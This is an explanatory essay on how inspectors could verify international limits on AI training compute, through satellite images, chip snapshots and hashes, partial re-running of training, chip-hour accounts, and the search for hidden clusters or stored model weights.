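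Recordings from such a sensor can last indefinitely if the inspectors keep them. So can satellite images, which can also cover places that nobody suspected at the time. Older satellite images showed the lower storey that North Korea later covered with earth. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show roughly when a data centre's builders cleared the land and finished the roof. Sharper commercial images can show when the cooling equipment arrived.

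Such a series can expose a false declaration. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, needs about two years of construction and a site larger than 450 football pitches, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, so satellites would have many chances to photograph it. The Federation of American Scientists found that images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee did not always match company announcements. If a government claimed that a building had been empty until June, a January picture of working chillers would contradict it.

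The picture would not show what was inside the building. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellite cameras cannot observe the chips, and even in its detailed entry for Omaha, Epoch AI marks as speculative the suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the site. Inspectors could calculate a rough upper limit on the work the building had done. With 10 megawatts of power, it might have run 10,000 H100s for a year, for a total of 87.6 million chip-hours. The images would look the same whether those chip-hours went into a forbidden model or into answering customers' questions.

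Old electricity records have the same limitation. They can show that a building used 10 megawatts throughout March, and an operator who claimed it was empty would have to explain that. But the method for detecting training from a building's power needs readings averaged over half a second or less. If a utility stores one reading every 15 minutes, each reading averages about 900 training cycles, and no later analysis can recover the pattern.

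## Verifying computations instead of counting chips

Inspectors who arrive months after a forbidden training run could learn about it if the chips had kept a record of their computations. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to make chips keep such records (Chinchilla is a language model). *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker and four colleagues, describes a more ambitious scheme to account for every large use of every known chip. Both proposals are forms of flow verification. The hazard of an AI chip depends on how it is used, and both proposals address this directly by having inspectors look for the forbidden computation rather than the hardware.

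### Snapshots of a model in training

A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds part of the weights and updates them at every step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupt the work and copy those weights at random moments, so that the operator cannot prepare for them. Shavit calculates that this would happen about once every ten days.

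The copy stays in the operator's storage, and the chip keeps only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so the operator cannot substitute another copy when inspectors ask for the original.

The snapshot is just a long list of numbers, so inspectors need the training record to interpret it. The record contains the run's settings, the data in the order the chips processed them, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. Training with the same settings and data produces almost the same weights, so a true record should lead to the snapshot. Shavit considers it plausible, but not proven, that it would be very hard for an operator to invent another believable record that leads to the same numbers. Inspectors can use a genuine record to calculate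 how many operations the training took, examine the data and test the finished model.

Inspectors would choose chips at random from an international directory of owners. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. The operator would have to supply a training record for every hash, even one from a small, lawful run, because a hash does not show the run's size.

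Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s continues a run past a limit of 10^25 operations and carries out another 10^25 over the next 30 days. At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip, the extra operations take about 3,860 chips. Each of these chips has a 95% chance of taking at least one snapshot in that time, so a chip picked at random from the full 100,000 has about a 3.7% chance of exposing the run. If inspectors check 62 chips that month, they have a 90% chance of finding at least one that exposes it. Snapshots from before the run passed the limit don't prove a violation, since the operator could lawfully have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit.

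Shavit estimated that about 232,000 inspections a year would be needed worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Together, those chips would have close to the world's computing power in 2026. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

This estimate assumes that every chip takes snapshots. Many existing chips lack the security features to stop an owner from replacing the firmware. Shavit also found no straightforward way for a chip to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would therefore exempt some chips for the time being. The inspectors' finding would then cover only the chips the owner had let them monitor, and an owner who wanted to hide a computation would run it on the others.

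### Repeating part of the run

Before inspectors rely on a training record, they have to check that the run happened as described. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original. Shavit instead adapts proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for proving who trained a model. Inspectors pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, they load the earlier checkpoint, rerun the training on the data listed for that segment and compare the result with the later checkpoint.

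Let A be the declared weights at the start of the segment, B the declared weights at the end, and C the weights that the inspectors obtain. The error is then

error = distance from C to B / distance from A to B

If the error is 0.01, the inspectors have missed the declared result by 1% of the distance that the weights moved.

Even an honest operator's error is usually above zero, because computers round their results. A machine that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it adds from left to right, but as 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The processing units in a GPU do not always finish in the same order, so the order of additions can change and the results of two runs of the same training slowly diverge. Inspectors have to tolerate this difference, but a larger tolerance makes it easier for a false record to pass.

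If 5% of the segments are false, inspectors who check 59 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. But a record that is false in only a few places would usually pass this check, so inspectors also need quick tests they can apply to every segment. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes several, such as plotting how far the weights move in each segment and looking for outliers in the model's error during training. Another test checks whether a checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly processed last. Baker and colleagues consider these strong defences but note that experiments with them have been limited. Researchers have already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning method, and a new attack might defeat the later tests too.

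*SciCheck* (2026) gives scientists a procedure for checking one another's work by re-running it. While training a model, a scientist saves the weights at the start and end of each segment and records which data the segment used. After each pass through the data, the scientist combines the hashes of these files into a single hash and enters it in a ledger. To save storage, the scientist then deletes all segments except those drawn for checking. A second scientist repeats the drawn segments. The ledger entry prevents the first scientist from rewriting the files after learning which ones the second will check.

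A treaty could use the same principle, but a government could spend far more on a forgery than a dishonest scientist could. Shavit suggests that the chips log a hash of the settings and data at the start of training, when the operator cannot yet know what the later snapshots will contain. This is harder with online reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data by trial and error during the run.

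Operators are unlikely to hand their weights and data to a rival's inspectors. Shavit therefore proposes re-running parts of the training in a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The operator loads the training record, programs repeat the chosen segments and test the model, and only a result such as "pass" leaves the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and guard the machines while the operator controls everything that goes out. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

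### Showing that the chips did nothing else

A training run can match its record while other chips in the same data centre train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to verify four claims: that the declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that the known chips did no other large work, and that there are no hidden clusters. They describe three technical ways to check what the known chips did.

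The most direct way to verify computations is to use security features inside the chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved control software, which can sign a certificate recording the code and data each job used. The chip could also count its certificates, so that an operator could not withhold one unnoticed. However, the inspectors would be relying on the same chips they suspect. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable security technologies from Intel and AMD. If the flaws were in the hardware, owners might have to replace the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

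Inspectors could instead attach a network tap, a separate device that records data passing between machines, and compare the recordings with the traffic that the declared work should produce. A connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep random samples or process the data immediately. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still considered it an unsolved problem to show from such recordings that a cluster had run only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* has since proposed traffic fingerprints, but the proposal leaves open how inspectors would check that the declared work was permitted.

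The third way combines partial re-running with external sensors, such as power meters. Re-running checks the declared work, and the sensors help inspectors judge whether the chips did anything more. Kimpson has since tested a current sensor on one H200, and Kimpson and colleagues have used simulations to test a method for reading a building's power meter.

Ansari rates inspectors' visits to data centres as currently deployable. The most demanding audits would add hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who defined these audits, quoted by Ansari, say they are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

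### A chip-hour account

Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could use such checks to show that it had no capacity left for a violation. It would keep a register of its chips' work, let inspectors verify the entries and then argue that too few chip-hours remained. An invented data centre with 10,000 chips might present this account for 90 days:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 × 90 × 24) | 21,600,000 |
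| Verified training | − 12,000,000 |
| Verified serving of users | − 7,000,000 |
| Verified idle time and repairs | − 1,952,000 |
| Unverified | 648,000 |

The inspectors have verified 97% of the time. The remaining 3% equals 300 chips running throughout the 90 days.

To convert this into operations, inspectors can use a formula from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers:

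operations = number of chips × active seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 300 such chips would perform roughly 9 × 10^23 useful operations.

That is less than a tenth of the 10^25 operations at which European law presumes a systemic risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes much lower limits. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The limit determines how much of the account inspectors can leave unverified:

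| Limit in operations | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the account |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 32% |
| 10^24 | 694,000 | 3.2% |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | 0.03% |

With 3% of its operations unverified, the data centre can easily show that it did not train a model above the European threshold during these 90 days. It can only just show that it did not break the draft treaty's ban, and it cannot rule out training that should have had approval. If the next account also leaves 3% unverified, the two remainders together are enough for a run of 10^24 operations.

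The share of chip time that inspectors must verify also rises with the number of chips a country has. If a country has 10 million chips and inspectors verify 97% of their time, the unverified time over 90 days is enough for about 9 × 10^26 operations, more than 90 times the European threshold. To rule out a run of 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to verify all but 0.03% of the chip-hours. Large plutonium plants present the same difficulty. Unverified hours scattered over many data centres would be less useful to a violator than the same hours on one cluster, but advances in distributed training would reduce that disadvantage.

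### How accurate the account can be

It is easy to calculate the data centre's available chip-hours, but much harder to determine how many the declared work required. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming.

Suppose the data centre declares a training run of 10^25 operations, and re-running confirms it. The run would have taken 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but only 5.6 million at 50%. If inspectors accept 40% but the operator achieved 50%, about 1.4 million chip-hours are free for other work. That is more than twice the remainder in the account, and they would appear in the books as verified training. If inspectors assume 50% but an honest operator managed only 40%, the operator could not explain the same 1.4 million chip-hours.

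To avoid false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help operators run their programs more efficiently, and perhaps compensate them. This would amount to giving technology to a rival, although Baker and colleagues expect the gains to be limited. Inspectors could also check whether the chips' power consumption over time matches the declared work, since a more efficient program might leave a different pattern.

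Even so, 97% may be too optimistic. The smallest margin that Kimpson and colleagues reached on the A100 was 5.9% of declared capacity. That would correspond to 590 of the 10,000 chips, almost twice the 300 in the account. The A100 is an older chip and the figure is a worst case, so newer equipment might allow a smaller margin, but someone would have to measure it.

### Why each check needs the other

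A chip-hour account starts with the number of chips. If the data centre declared 10,000 chips but had 10,300, the other 300 could supply 648,000 chip-hours in 90 days. Inspectors could verify every declared hour and still miss this computing power, which equals the 3% remainder. Only checking the stock of chips, through sellers' records, the chip balance or a search for buildings, could reveal the extra chips.

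Stock verification, by contrast, cannot show what the chips are being used for. Inspectors could find all 10,000 chips in the right racks, with genuine serial numbers and correct fingerprints, while the chips were training a forbidden model. The count might also reveal that 300 chips were missing, but not whether they were training a model, serving customers or broken and in storage.

The checks inspectors need depend on what the agreement limits. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments can set a threshold either as a total number of operations or as a processing speed. If an agreement caps the combined speed of the chips a state may own, stock verification is enough, since the rule does not depend on how the state uses them. A limit on the total operations in a training run requires checks on both the stock of chips and their use, because a small cluster can reach the limit by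 running longer. For example, 300 chips each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would reach 10^24 operations in about 96 days.

Baker and colleagues expect a violator to choose the route on which inspectors are least likely to catch it. Suppose flow checks have a 95% chance of exposing a forbidden run on known chips, while stock checks have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden cluster. A careful government would hide a cluster, so its risk of discovery would be about 30%. Improving the flow checks to 99% would not change that risk. Flow checks would still be useful, because without them the government could use its declared chips without having to buy and hide others.

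The two kinds of check can also confirm each other's results. If an operator secretly moves registered chips to another site, a count might reveal empty racks, and the account might show that too few chips remained for the declared work.

Some designs would extend flow verification to chips that inspectors have not found. A chip could be built to run at full speed only if it regularly received a licence, which inspectors would issue after checking its work. A hidden cluster would soon become useless. Baker and colleagues warn that making such chips resistant to tampering by their owners is a major technical challenge. The chips would also give whoever controlled the licences the power to disable another country's computers, unless several parties had to approve it. Older chips that do not need a licence would keep working.

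### The trained model as evidence

The operator of a forbidden training run will usually want to keep the model. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The weights do not decay and every copy can be exact, so a trained model could last as well as plutonium dust if somebody keeps the file.

Inspectors who found such a file could test the model for dangerous abilities and look for passages it had memorised from its training data. If the model could describe an event of March 2026 without looking it up, some of its training must have happened after that event. Strong abilities would suggest that somebody had used a lot of computing power, although better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

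The weights file need not show which chips produced it, and whoever has it may have copied it from someone else. Finding the file in a country would therefore be weak evidence that the model was trained there, much as uranium particles found in Iran did not show where the uranium had been processed.

A hash in a chip's log could link the model to the hardware, but it would be computed from the weights at one moment in training, and later steps would have changed them. Inspectors would need a training record that connected those earlier weights to the finished model. If the chip had never logged anything, they would have no hash to match.

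Failing to find a model is very weak evidence that nobody trained one. The operator can delete the file or store it in another country, and a deleted model leaves no particles in the room. Testing public AI products would miss a model that a government used only in secret. Baker and colleagues recommend accounting for chips rather than data or algorithms partly because stored data take up little space.

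Deleting every copy of the model would also destroy what the operator broke the agreement to get. A government that wants to benefit from the model has to keep a copy and let people use it, and those people may talk. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the use of national intelligence. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, excluding many of the people who build and maintain data centres. A secret project could employ a smaller, more closely watched team, especially if AI systems did more of the engineering.
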